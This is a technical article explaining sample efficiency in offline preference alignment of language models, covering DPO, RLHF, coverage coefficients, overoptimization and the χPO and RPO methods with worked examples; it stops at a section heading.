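# Sample efficiency in offline preference alignment: how much can be learned from a fixed set of comparisons

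## How models learn from a fixed set of preferences, and what sample efficiency means

Offline preference alignment trains a language model on a fixed collection of judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. "Offline" means nobody collects further judgements during the training. The best-known algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It became popular because it needs no separate scoring model and no sampling from the language model during training.

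Human preference judgements are expensive to collect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the training set for one task, summarising Reddit posts, took thousands of labeller hours. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of the reward model, a network that predicts which summary people will prefer, by only about 1.1%. Sample efficiency is how much a method learns from each comparison. Researchers disagree on whether current methods, especially DPO, learn as much as they could from a fixed dataset.

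### What a preference dataset contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a judge preferred. In the TL;DR dataset, the prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are summaries of it. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice before a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. Another model's summary leaves this out but mentions that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. The judge records which summary is better, but not why, and usually not by how much.

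Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. The summaries came from the model being trained, the model it started from, various baselines and the people who had written the posts. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful judges would dispute many of the labels.

The AI company Anthropic collected a larger set, HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful" and "harmless"), and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. The core of the dataset holds 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from "red-teaming", in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful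 one. Another 54,000 comparisons, nearly all for helpfulness, involve replies that an early preference model had selected, most often as the best of 16. The last 22,000 involve models that Anthropic retrained about once a week on the growing data. Workers could also state how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest equally, regardless of strength. Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average.

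Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4 instead of human judges. They had four models from a pool of 17 answer each of 63,967 instructions, then asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. By their count, the scores yield 340,025 pairs. The experiments in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) use a version with only 61,100 training pairs, because it pairs the top-scoring answer with just one of the other three, chosen at random.

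Theorists treat a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The data-generating policy is the model, or mix of models, that wrote the responses in the dataset. The reference policy is the model as it stands before preference training, and training penalises departures from it. Theorists often assume that the two are the same, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) do in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In practice they often differ. When Rafailov and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, they had no access to the model that wrote the replies, so they made a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred replies, hoping to narrow the gap between the two policies. In UltraFeedback, the responses came from 17 models, so no single reference policy can match them all.

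### From comparisons to a policy

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about how judges choose. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), a number that measures its quality, and that judges choose between a and b with probabilities that depend on the two rewards:

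P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If a has reward 3 and b has reward 2, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that a judge picks a with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change it.

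The assumption rules out cycles, in which judges prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Importance of Online Data*. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider the assumption unreasonable for judgements pooled from many raters, though they adopt it for most of their analysis.

The older way of using the comparisons has two stages. Developers first fit an explicit reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They adjust it so that the observed choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is, they maximise the sum of log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over all pairs, where a is the preferred response. They then train the policy π to earn a high score from this model without straying far from the reference policy, π_ref:

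maximise the average of r(x, a) − β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)], with a drawn from π

The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps it near the kind of text that the reward model was trained on. The second stage requires reinforcement learning, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the policy has to generate new responses throughout. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

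DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. Take one prompt x and any reward r. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise the average of log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − r(x, a)/β

Since r(x, a)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x, a)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, into the denominator:

minimise the average of log{π(a | x) / [π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β)]}

The new denominator is the reference policy with good responses scaled up and bad ones scaled down. It is almost a policy itself, except that its values over all responses do not sum to one. Call their sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and divide by it:

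π_r(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

π_r is a probability distribution, and we can use it to rewrite the quantity to minimise as the average of log[π(a | x) / π_r(a | x)], minus log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is the KL divergence between π and π_r, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So π_r is the optimal policy for the reward r.

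Knowing this formula does not yet help, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, a) = β log[π_r(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can report. Replacing π_r by the policy in training, π, and taking the negative logarithm of the predicted probability gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the judge preferred a to b:

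loss = −log σ(β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)])

The term β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] is the implicit reward of response a, so the policy also serves as a reward model. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. If β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. DPO then predicts that a judge picks the preferred response only 53% of the time. To predict the 73% of the earlier example, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. Such factors do occur, because the probability of a long response is a product over hundreds of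 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). DPO can therefore change a policy a great deal to fit a modest preference.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage route and DPO return the same policy, however many pairs there are and whatever they cover, if three conditions hold: reward models and policies can express exactly the same reward functions, the model can represent the best policy, and optimisation is perfect. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Another difference is that the DPO loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset, while the two-stage route scores and penalises the responses that the policy currently writes.

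### New responses and new labels

The word "online" causes confusion because researchers use it for different things. Song and colleagues use it for methods in which the model writes new responses, even if every score comes from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. Huang and colleagues use it for methods that keep collecting feedback from people or from other AI systems. Three operations need separate names.

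A model can generate new responses using only computing time, and these can be labeled either by people or by a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. Human labels cost money but provide new information about people's preferences. The reward model's labels are treated as new data in training, but they contain no information about preferences that was not already in the old pairs. Both Swamy and colleagues and Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, invoke the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. The theorem limits what can be learned from the old pairs, but it does not guarantee that a given algorithm will learn all of it. Processing can still make the existing information easier to use, just as sorting a telephone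 directory by number makes it easier to look up whose number it is.

A fourth case, often not distinguished from the others, uses a ready-made reward model from outside the project. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had their model answer real user prompts and ranked the answers with one such reward model, Athene-RM-8B. An outside reward model indirectly adds other people's preference judgements. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a method with such a model beats DPO on a small fixed dataset, the result is to be expected because the method had more preference data. A difference between the two methods bears on sample efficiency only when both start from the same comparisons.

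How often the responses are refreshed is a separate setting. Lanchantin and colleagues describe it by s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Offline training never refreshes this model, so s is infinite. On-policy training refreshes it after every update (s = 1). "Semi-online" runs, with s between 5 and 100, fall in between, as do the slower iterative methods, which train on a whole batch of responses before the improved model writes the next batch.

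| Procedure | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | New information about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | The models behind the dataset | The dataset's original judges | None |
| Two-stage route | The model in training | A reward model fitted to the same dataset | None |
| Semi-online DPO with an outside reward model | A recent copy of the model in training | A reward model fitted to other judgements | Yes, second-hand |
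| Last part of HH-RLHF | Models that Anthropic retrained about weekly | Crowdworkers | Yes |

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies the methods by the same two criteria. DPO uses genuine labels on responses that the policy may no longer generate, while RLHF uses the policy's own responses with estimated labels.

### Regret, sample complexity and coverage

To compare how much methods learn from the same data, theorists measure a policy π by J(π), the average true reward of its responses. The true reward is the hidden one behind the judges' choices, not a reward model's estimate. Regret is the J of a comparison policy, which may be the best possible policy or just a good one, minus the J of the learned policy. If the comparison policy averages 0.8 and the learned one 0.7, the regret is 0.1. Sample complexity is the number of preference pairs a method needs to bring regret below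 a chosen tolerance ε, and a method that needs fewer pairs is more sample-efficient.

That number depends heavily on which responses the dataset happens to contain. The usual measure is the coverage coefficient. For a policy π and a data-generating policy μ,

C(π) = the average of π(a | x) / μ(a | x), with a drawn from π

A policy identical to the data-generating one has C = 1, the smallest possible value. Suppose instead that a policy always gives the same response to a single prompt. If the data-generating policy gives that response with probability 1/2, then C = 1 / (1/2) = 2. If it gives the response with probability 1/200, then C = 1 / (1/200) = 200. In both cases, C is the average number of responses one would have to sample from the data-generating policy to see that response once. A policy that gives each of these two responses half the time has C = ½ × 1 + ½ × 100 = 50.5, and the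 rare response contributes 50 of that total.

In many bounds, the required number of pairs grows in proportion to C/ε². Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.1 would then require 200 pairs for the common response and 20,000 for the rare one. How good a guarantee is depends on which C enters the formula.

Suppose the data-generating policy gives one decent answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over a hundred rare answers, each with probability 1/200. A dataset of 200 pairs contains 400 responses, so the decent answer appears about 200 times and each rare one about twice. Some of the rare answers will have won all their comparisons by luck, and a learner that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward will tend to choose one of these. To avoid this reliably, it needs enough data to reveal which rare answers won only by luck, so its sample complexity depends on the largest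 C of any policy it could choose, here 200. This is an all-policy guarantee. A learner that marks down answers the data have barely tested, a principle called pessimism, can choose the decent answer instead. The number of pairs it needs to match a policy that always gives that answer depends only on that policy's own C, which is 2. Theorists call this single-policy coverage or, more technically, single-policy concentrability, and Huang and colleagues describe it as the gold standard of offline reinforcement learning. Because the data-generating policy has C = 1, a learner with such a guarantee will never do much worse than the policy it started from, provided that this policy also generated the data.

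A pessimistic learner still needs many comparisons to learn about rare answers. If one of the hundred rare answers is much better than all the others, competing with a policy that gives this answer takes as many comparisons as C = 200 requires, just as it would for a learner that isn't pessimistic.

The gap between the two guarantees is enormous for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses, so the data-generating policy must give at least one of them a probability of one in 2.5 billion or less. If the model could learn to give that response every time, the largest C is at least 2.5 billion. Song and colleagues use a stricter version of the coefficient, the largest ratio between the two policies on any response instead of the average, and it has the same problem. An all-policy guarantee for a flexible language model is therefore very weak, which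 is why theorists put so much effort into doing without one.

### Overoptimization

The false favourites in the example correspond to overoptimization in real training, where the true quality of a model's responses falls while the training objective keeps improving. In an early study of this effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Anthropic looked for the same effect by splitting its data in two, fitting a preference model to each half, and training a policy against one of them. The policy's scores rose similarly under both models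 up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored it higher than the other did.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it is not immune to overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in one of their runs and asked whether it was an example. He and colleagues trained DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how accurately the policy predicted judgements on pairs held back from training as it moved away from its reference. They also tracked its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to the reference policy's. The accuracy kept rising even after the win rate had peaked and begun to fall.

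That result rules out the most familiar explanation, that the model had merely memorised its training pairs, because memorisation would have made it do worse on held-out pairs, and it did better. Its ranking of the responses in the dataset improved while the responses it generated got worse. An RLHF run in the same experiments showed no such decline over the range that He and colleagues tested, though at small distances from the reference policy DPO had the higher win rate for the same KL divergence. Huang and colleagues also distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. They describe the problem as counterfactual, because the dataset does not cover all the responses a policy might give and so cannot be used to check what would happen if the policy gave the missing ones.

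They then ask what causes the problem. The pairs may lack the information a learner would need, in which case no change of algorithm can help. Or present algorithms may be, in their words, "not making the most of the data they have", for instance because they optimise the wrong objective, in which case a better algorithm would learn more from the same comparisons.

Current research offers four answers. Huang and colleagues blame the algorithms for acting on reward estimates that the data do not support, and they propose χPO, a more cautious objective that changes one line of DPO. Zhang and colleagues blame DPO's use of the policy as its own reward model, because in their experiments a separate network fitted to the same pairs scored new responses more accurately. A third answer is that the information is missing from the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference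 Learning* (2026) provides the main support for this view, a lower bound that applies to every learner that sees only pairs from the starting policy. The fourth answer is that the problem arises before training, when people compare the wrong responses and datasets record too little of what the judges could have reported. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses the choice of responses.

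## The view that algorithms trust estimates the data do not support

No algorithm can discover how people would judge a response that a fixed dataset leaves out. Huang and colleagues accept this, but argue that DPO and ordinary RLHF learn less from the data than they could, because both treat the estimated reward of an untested response as no less reliable than that of a response compared hundreds of times. As proof, they offer another algorithm, χPO (χ is the Greek letter chi). If χPO provably learns more than DPO from the same pairs, then the pairs contained information that DPO failed to use.

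### Pessimism

χPO is based on pessimism, which in offline reinforcement learning means assuming the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. Theorists have known for years how to do this for small problems. One method subtracts a measure of uncertainty from each estimated reward. Another considers every reward model that fits the comparisons about equally well and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case score. Both are hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows how to compute a trustworthy uncertainty for every possible response or how to search the whole set of plausible reward models. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) rejects the second method as unscalable for this reason. In practice, developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy close to the reference model. This is still the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026,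 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy also generated the responses in the dataset, so the same ratio, π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x), enters both the KL penalty and the coverage coefficient C. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of this ratio, while C averages the ratio itself, so C grows much faster as responses get rarer. Suppose a policy always gives the same response. If the reference policy gives that response with probability 1/200, the KL divergence is log 200, or 5.3, and C is 200. If the probability is one in a billion, the KL divergence is 20.7 and C is a billion. Testing the rarer response takes five million times as much data, but the KL penalty for moving to it is only four times as large. With β = 0.01, the penalty for the rarer response is 0.21, so an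 estimated reward gain of 0.22 makes the move look worthwhile, even though the dataset almost certainly doesn't include that response.

The remedy is a penalty that grows as fast as the need for data. The χ² divergence between two policies is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)², with responses drawn from π_ref, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. A χ² penalty is therefore the policy's own coverage coefficient, apart from constants.

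If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Huang and colleagues add a χ² penalty, which lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,026 to about 11.

A developer could instead keep the KL penalty and raise β. With β = 1, the factor can't exceed 2.7. But the larger β restrains well-tested responses as tightly as untested ones, so the policy learns little even where comparisons are plentiful. Huang and colleagues call this effect "bias", and they judge a penalty by how little bias it adds in preventing overoptimization.

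### Deriving χPO

DPO relies on a formula that recovers the reward from the best policy under a KL penalty. χPO needs a similar formula for the new penalty. For a prompt x, let w(a) = π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of response a. The KL and χ² penalties are both averages of a function f(w) over responses drawn from the reference policy, with f(w) = w log w for KL and f(w) = ½(w − 1)² for χ².

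At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. The marginal value of probability, r(x, a) − β f′(w(a)), must therefore be the same for every response. Calling this common value λ(x) gives

r(x, a) = β f′(w(a)) + λ(x)

For KL, f′(w) = log w + 1, and absorbing the 1 into the constant gives DPO's formula. For χ², f′(w) = w − 1, so the probability ratio rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. This linear relationship makes the policy cautious, but the line falls below zero for low rewards. Since probabilities can't be negative, the best policy gives every sufficiently bad response a probability of exactly zero. The formula can't recover the rewards of these responses, because they all have the same probability even if some are much worse than others.

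Huang and colleagues fix this by using both penalties together. The sum of the two functions has the derivative

f′(w) = w + log w

As w approaches zero, log w falls without limit, so every reward matches some positive probability. The KL part is needed only for this step. Its weight hardly matters, since Huang and colleagues get the same guarantee from w + γ log w for any positive γ up to 1.

The rest follows DPO's derivation: the constant λ(x) cancels, and for a pair in which the judge preferred a to b the loss is

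loss = −log σ(β[w(a) + log w(a)] − β[w(b) + log w(b)])

Huang and colleagues replace log w in DPO with w + log w, which changes one line of code. They also clip the difference inside σ to the range from −2R to 2R, and leave the rest of DPO unchanged.

The limit of 1 + R/β also follows from the new formula. The ratios w average 1 over the reference policy, so at least one response has w no greater than 1, and for that response w + log w is at most 1. Two rewards differ by at most R, so w + log w is at most 1 + R/β for every response. If w is greater than 1, log w is positive, so w is less than 1 + R/β.

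With β = 0.1, DPO can fit a 73% preference only if the ratio of w(a) to w(b) is about 22,000, as calculated earlier. χPO can fit the same preference with w(a) = 7.9 and w(b) = 0.57, a ratio of 14.

### The guarantee

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues makes several assumptions. Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R. Both responses in each of the n pairs are independent draws from the reference policy. The set Π of policies that the model can represent includes the best policy under the mixed penalty and the true reward, a condition known as realizability. Finally, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than some number V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that χPO learns satisfies, for every comparison policy π*,

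regret ≤ A √(C(π*)/n) + β C(π*) + B/(βn)

A and B depend on V, exponentially on R, and on the logarithm of |Π|/δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The middle term is the bias, which grows with β, and the last is the overoptimization error, which shrinks as β grows. Setting β in proportion to 1/√(C(π*) n) balances these two terms, and all three are then of order √(C(π*)/n). χPO therefore needs a number of pairs proportional to C(π*)/ε² to bring regret below ε.

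This is a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite earlier results, including those of Song and colleagues, that give only an all-policy guarantee for DPO, even if the comparison policy is well covered.

Limiting the implicit rewards to V amounts to assuming that no policy in Π raises any response's probability by more than a factor of about V/β. Huang and colleagues argue that with a χ² penalty this assumption excludes no policy worth having, although it looks like assuming good coverage for every policy and so assuming the problem away. The ideal policy raises no probability by more than a factor of 1 + R/β, so one can discard every policy that does. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy may raise a probability by a factor of exp(R/β), so the same limit could exclude it. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, the two factors are 101 for χ² and roughly 10^43 for KL.

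### Why the penalty removes the dependence on coverage

The proof shows what the χ² penalty does that a KL penalty can't. It starts with the implicit reward of the policy χPO learns. With enough pairs, this reward is accurate on average for responses like those in the dataset. Let e be its root-mean-square error in the reward gap between two such responses. Then e² shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The next step is to ask how wrong the same reward can be for the responses of some other policy π. The average error over responses from π equals the average of w times the error over responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of w², times e. The average of w² over the reference policy is just C(π), so

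error under π ≤ √C(π) × e

If e = 0.05, the error is at most 0.07 for a policy with C = 2 but may reach 0.71 for a policy with C = 200. When rewards range from 0 to 1, an error that large makes the estimate nearly useless.

Huang and colleagues then prove that the learned policy is the best possible one under its own implicit reward, once the mixed penalty is subtracted. It therefore scores at least as well on this measure as the comparison policy π*. If its true reward is nevertheless lower, either the measure underrated π* or it overrated the learned policy. Ignoring constant factors, these two errors are at most

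√C(π*) × e + β C(π*) for underrating π*

√Ĉ × e − β Ĉ for overrating the learned policy

where Ĉ is the learned policy's own coverage coefficient. Ĉ is the dangerous quantity, because nothing in the data stops the learner from ending up with a badly covered policy. But the penalty enters the second line with a minus sign and grows faster than the error. Whatever Ĉ is, the second line can't exceed e²/(4β). With e and β both 0.05, that is 0.0125. The learned policy's coverage has dropped out, and only C(π*) remains.

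The argument fails with KL alone. A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log C, because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The second line would become √Ĉ × e minus at most β log Ĉ. A square root eventually outgrows any multiple of a logarithm, so the bound would depend on the worst-covered policy the learner could choose.

### An example with four responses

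Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses. For n = 100 pairs, their example looks like this:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Reward under the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 |

One of the learner's two candidate reward models is correct, and they differ only on the two rare responses. The dataset contains 200 responses, and the chance that it includes neither rare one is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. In that case both models fit the data equally well, and Huang and colleagues assume the learner picks the wrong one.

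No method can reliably match a policy that always gives the best response, because that policy has C = 200 and there are only 100 pairs. A policy that always gives the baseline response has C = 2 and earns 0.5, so a good method should do at least about as well as that.

DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the wrong model's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, the products are 0.5 × exp(5) = 74.2 for the baseline, 0.005 × exp(10) = 110.1 for the bad response, and about 0.5 for the other two combined. After rescaling, the bad response has a probability of 60% and the baseline 40%. The average true reward is 0.20, and the regret is 0.30.

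For χPO, w + log w must equal r/β plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant is about −2.51, which gives w = 1.87 for the baseline, 5.74 for the bad response and 0.076 for the others. The bad response gets a probability of 3% and the baseline 93%, and the regret is 0.03. Both methods used the same wrong reward model and differ only in how far they shifted the probabilities in response to it.

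The example also reproduces a puzzling result from real training runs, in which DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. Only the baseline and the filler appear in the data. DPO lowers the baseline's probability from 50% to 40% and the filler's from 49% to 0.3%, because it shifts probability to a response that no judge saw. χPO instead raises the baseline's probability.

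But β = 0.1 is an unlucky choice for DPO. The same calculation for other settings gives a more mixed picture:

| Pairs | β | DPO: probability of bad response | DPO: regret | χPO: probability of bad response | χPO: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.50 | 24% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.08 | 2% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.2% | 0.001 |
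| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.03% | 0.020 |

At β = 0.2, DPO does better than χPO. χPO gives the bad response less probability, but it is less sensitive to differences in reward, so it leaves about 20% on the filler, compared with DPO's 7%. For a fair comparison, each method should use its own best β. With 100 pairs, DPO's lowest regret is then about 0.08 and χPO's about 0.02. With 10,000 pairs, both are small, at about 0.010 and 0.0003, but the ratio between them has grown from about four to about thirty. If β instead shrinks as 1/√n, the rate recommended in the theory of χPO, DPO's regret rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while χPO's falls from 0.03 to 0.001.

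Huang and colleagues need a second prompt to rule out every β for DPO. On this prompt, the baseline is better than the other responses by only a small amount, proportional to 1/log n, and exploiting such a small gap requires a small β. But a small β causes high regret on the first prompt. They prove that, with a probability of at least 6%, DPO's regret stays above a fixed constant for β below 1/(2 log n), and above a multiple of 1/log n for larger β. χPO's regret shrinks as 1/√n. DPO's lower bound for larger β is only about 0.005 at 10,000 pairs, but it falls so slowly that halving it takes 100 million pairs.

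The example assumes that the tie is resolved against DPO. If a coin flip decided it, DPO at β = 0.1 would gain 0.30 over the baseline as often as it lost 0.30. Its average reward in these cases would be 0.499, slightly above χPO's 0.481. Pessimism would then protect against the loss but lower the average reward. It raises the average when untested responses tend to be worse than their estimates, as they are when a learner picks the highest of many noisy estimates and most rare responses are bad. This seems true of language, where most unusual replies to a prompt are worse than the usual ones, but the example doesn't establish it.

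### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler remedy appeared earlier. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add to the DPO loss a term that rewards the policy for imitating the preferred responses:

loss = DPO loss − ηβ × the average of log π(a | x) over preferred responses a

They call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO), and Huang and colleagues call it DPO+SFT, after supervised fine-tuning. To see how it can help, suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and the data contain a single pair in which the judge preferred a to b. DPO can minimize its loss by giving b a probability of zero, whatever probability it gives a. A policy that splits its answers evenly between a and c therefore fits the data perfectly, even if c is the worst of the three. With the extra term, the policy with the lowest loss always answers a.

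Liu and colleagues derive the term from pessimism. They imagine an adversary who, for each policy, picks a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low score relative to a baseline policy. The learner chooses the policy that does best against this adversary, after a KL penalty. This maximin problem is impractical to solve for a language model, but it becomes much easier if the order of play can be reversed, so that the adversary commits to a reward model first and the learner then responds. The learner's best response to a reward r is the KL-optimal policy π_r, which achieves a value of β log Z(x). Subtracting the baseline policy's reward, β log[π_r(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x), removes Z(x) and leaves −β log π_r(a | x) plus a constant. This is the supervised loss on the baseline policy's responses, which Liu and colleagues take to be the preferred responses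 in the dataset.

For the original maximin problem, they prove that regret shrinks as 1/√n and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient that involves only the comparison policy and the baseline. This coefficient measures how far errors in the reward model can carry over from the data, and it can be much smaller than a ratio of probabilities. The result holds for any class of reward models that contains the true one. Extending it to the loss that developers would use requires a further condition, because the order of maximization and minimization generally matters. The two problems have the same solution if the class of reward models is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, or satisfies a slightly weaker version of this condition. Linear models meet this requirement, but neural networks of a fixed design generally don't, because there may be no setting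 of the weights that reproduces the average of two other networks' outputs.

Huang and colleagues use the example above to show that the condition matters. Their class contains two reward models but not their average. In the maximin problem, the adversary moves second. If the learner favours either rare response, the adversary picks the model that rates it as bad, so the learner stays with the baseline. In the reversed problem, the adversary moves first. Both models fit the data equally well and leave the learner equally well off, so the adversary may choose the wrong one, and the learner's best reply is then the DPO policy that favours the bad response. The supervised term doesn't break the tie, because it involves only the baseline and the filler, which have the same probabilities under both candidate policies. The lower bounds on DPO's regret therefore also apply to DPO+SFT, whatever the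 weight on the supervised term.

If the class did contain the average of the two models, the adversary would choose it, because it leaves the learner the least to gain. Neither rare response would then look better than the baseline. This suggests some caution about the counterexample, since a class of two reward models is about as far from convex as a class can be, while a large network can approximate many averages. Huang and colleagues have shown that the guarantee can't hold for every class of models, but how far a particular language model falls short of convexity has to be measured.

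Liu and colleagues tested their method, RPO, on two models of about 7 billion parameters. For both, the log probability of preferred responses stayed well above its level under DPO, as the theory predicts. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO on 150 held-out prompts per model, by 56% to 44% for the first model and 54% to 46% for the second. These margins are weak evidence, because chance alone produces a deviation of about 4 percentage points with 150 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, RPO's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 23.3% compared with DPO's 21.2% for the first model, and 15.5% compared with 15.4% for the second.

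### Limits of χPO's guarantee

χPO's theorem doesn't need convexity, but its other assumptions are demanding. Realizability requires the model to be able to represent the policy that would be best if one could choose any probabilities at all for every prompt. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that this calls for a very expressive class of policies. The target also changes with β, so a model that can represent it for one setting may not do so for another.

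The best value of β depends on C(π*), the coverage of the policy developers hope to match. Developers don't know this coverage. They can instead set β in proportion to 1/√n, but regret then grows with C instead of √C, and the number of pairs needed grows with C² instead of C. The difference is slight when C = 2, but when C = 200 the factor is 40,000 instead of 200. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the policies come from a class of reward models that contains the true one, a single β gives the better rate against all comparison policies at once. They say they don't know how to find it from data.

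The theorem also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences are allowed to form cycles. Corrupted labels are less of an obstacle. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset in which an arbitrary process, instead of the judges' true preferences, determines some fraction of the labels. The logarithmic loss of DPO and χPO has no upper limit, so one such label can do great damage. Zhou, Wu and colleagues replace this loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which never exceeds 1, and keep a guarantee that depends on single-policy coverage.

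Practice most plainly violates the assumption that the reference policy wrote the responses. Proprietary models wrote some of the responses in UltraFeedback, and a developer who trains a smaller model can't look up the probabilities that GPT-4, for example, assigned to its answers. χPO then penalises departures from a policy that didn't write the responses. It applies no penalty to a response that this policy often gives, even if the response never appears in the data, and a heavy one to a response that the policy would rarely write, even if judges compared it many times. The whole proof depends on a link between the penalty and the uncertainty of the reward, and that link no longer holds.

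χPO may still work in such cases, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Experiments have so far left the matter open: χPO had a higher average win rate than DPO at every setting that Huang and colleagues tried on a summarisation task, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the benefits of χ² regularization. Barla and colleagues avoid the assumption with a method called PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which they agree. Their proof, however, covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and the number of pairs it requires grows with the length of that list. They describe a guarantee that allows both an unknown data-generating policy and a general class of models as the most important open question in this line of work.

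## The view that a policy is a poor substitute for a reward model

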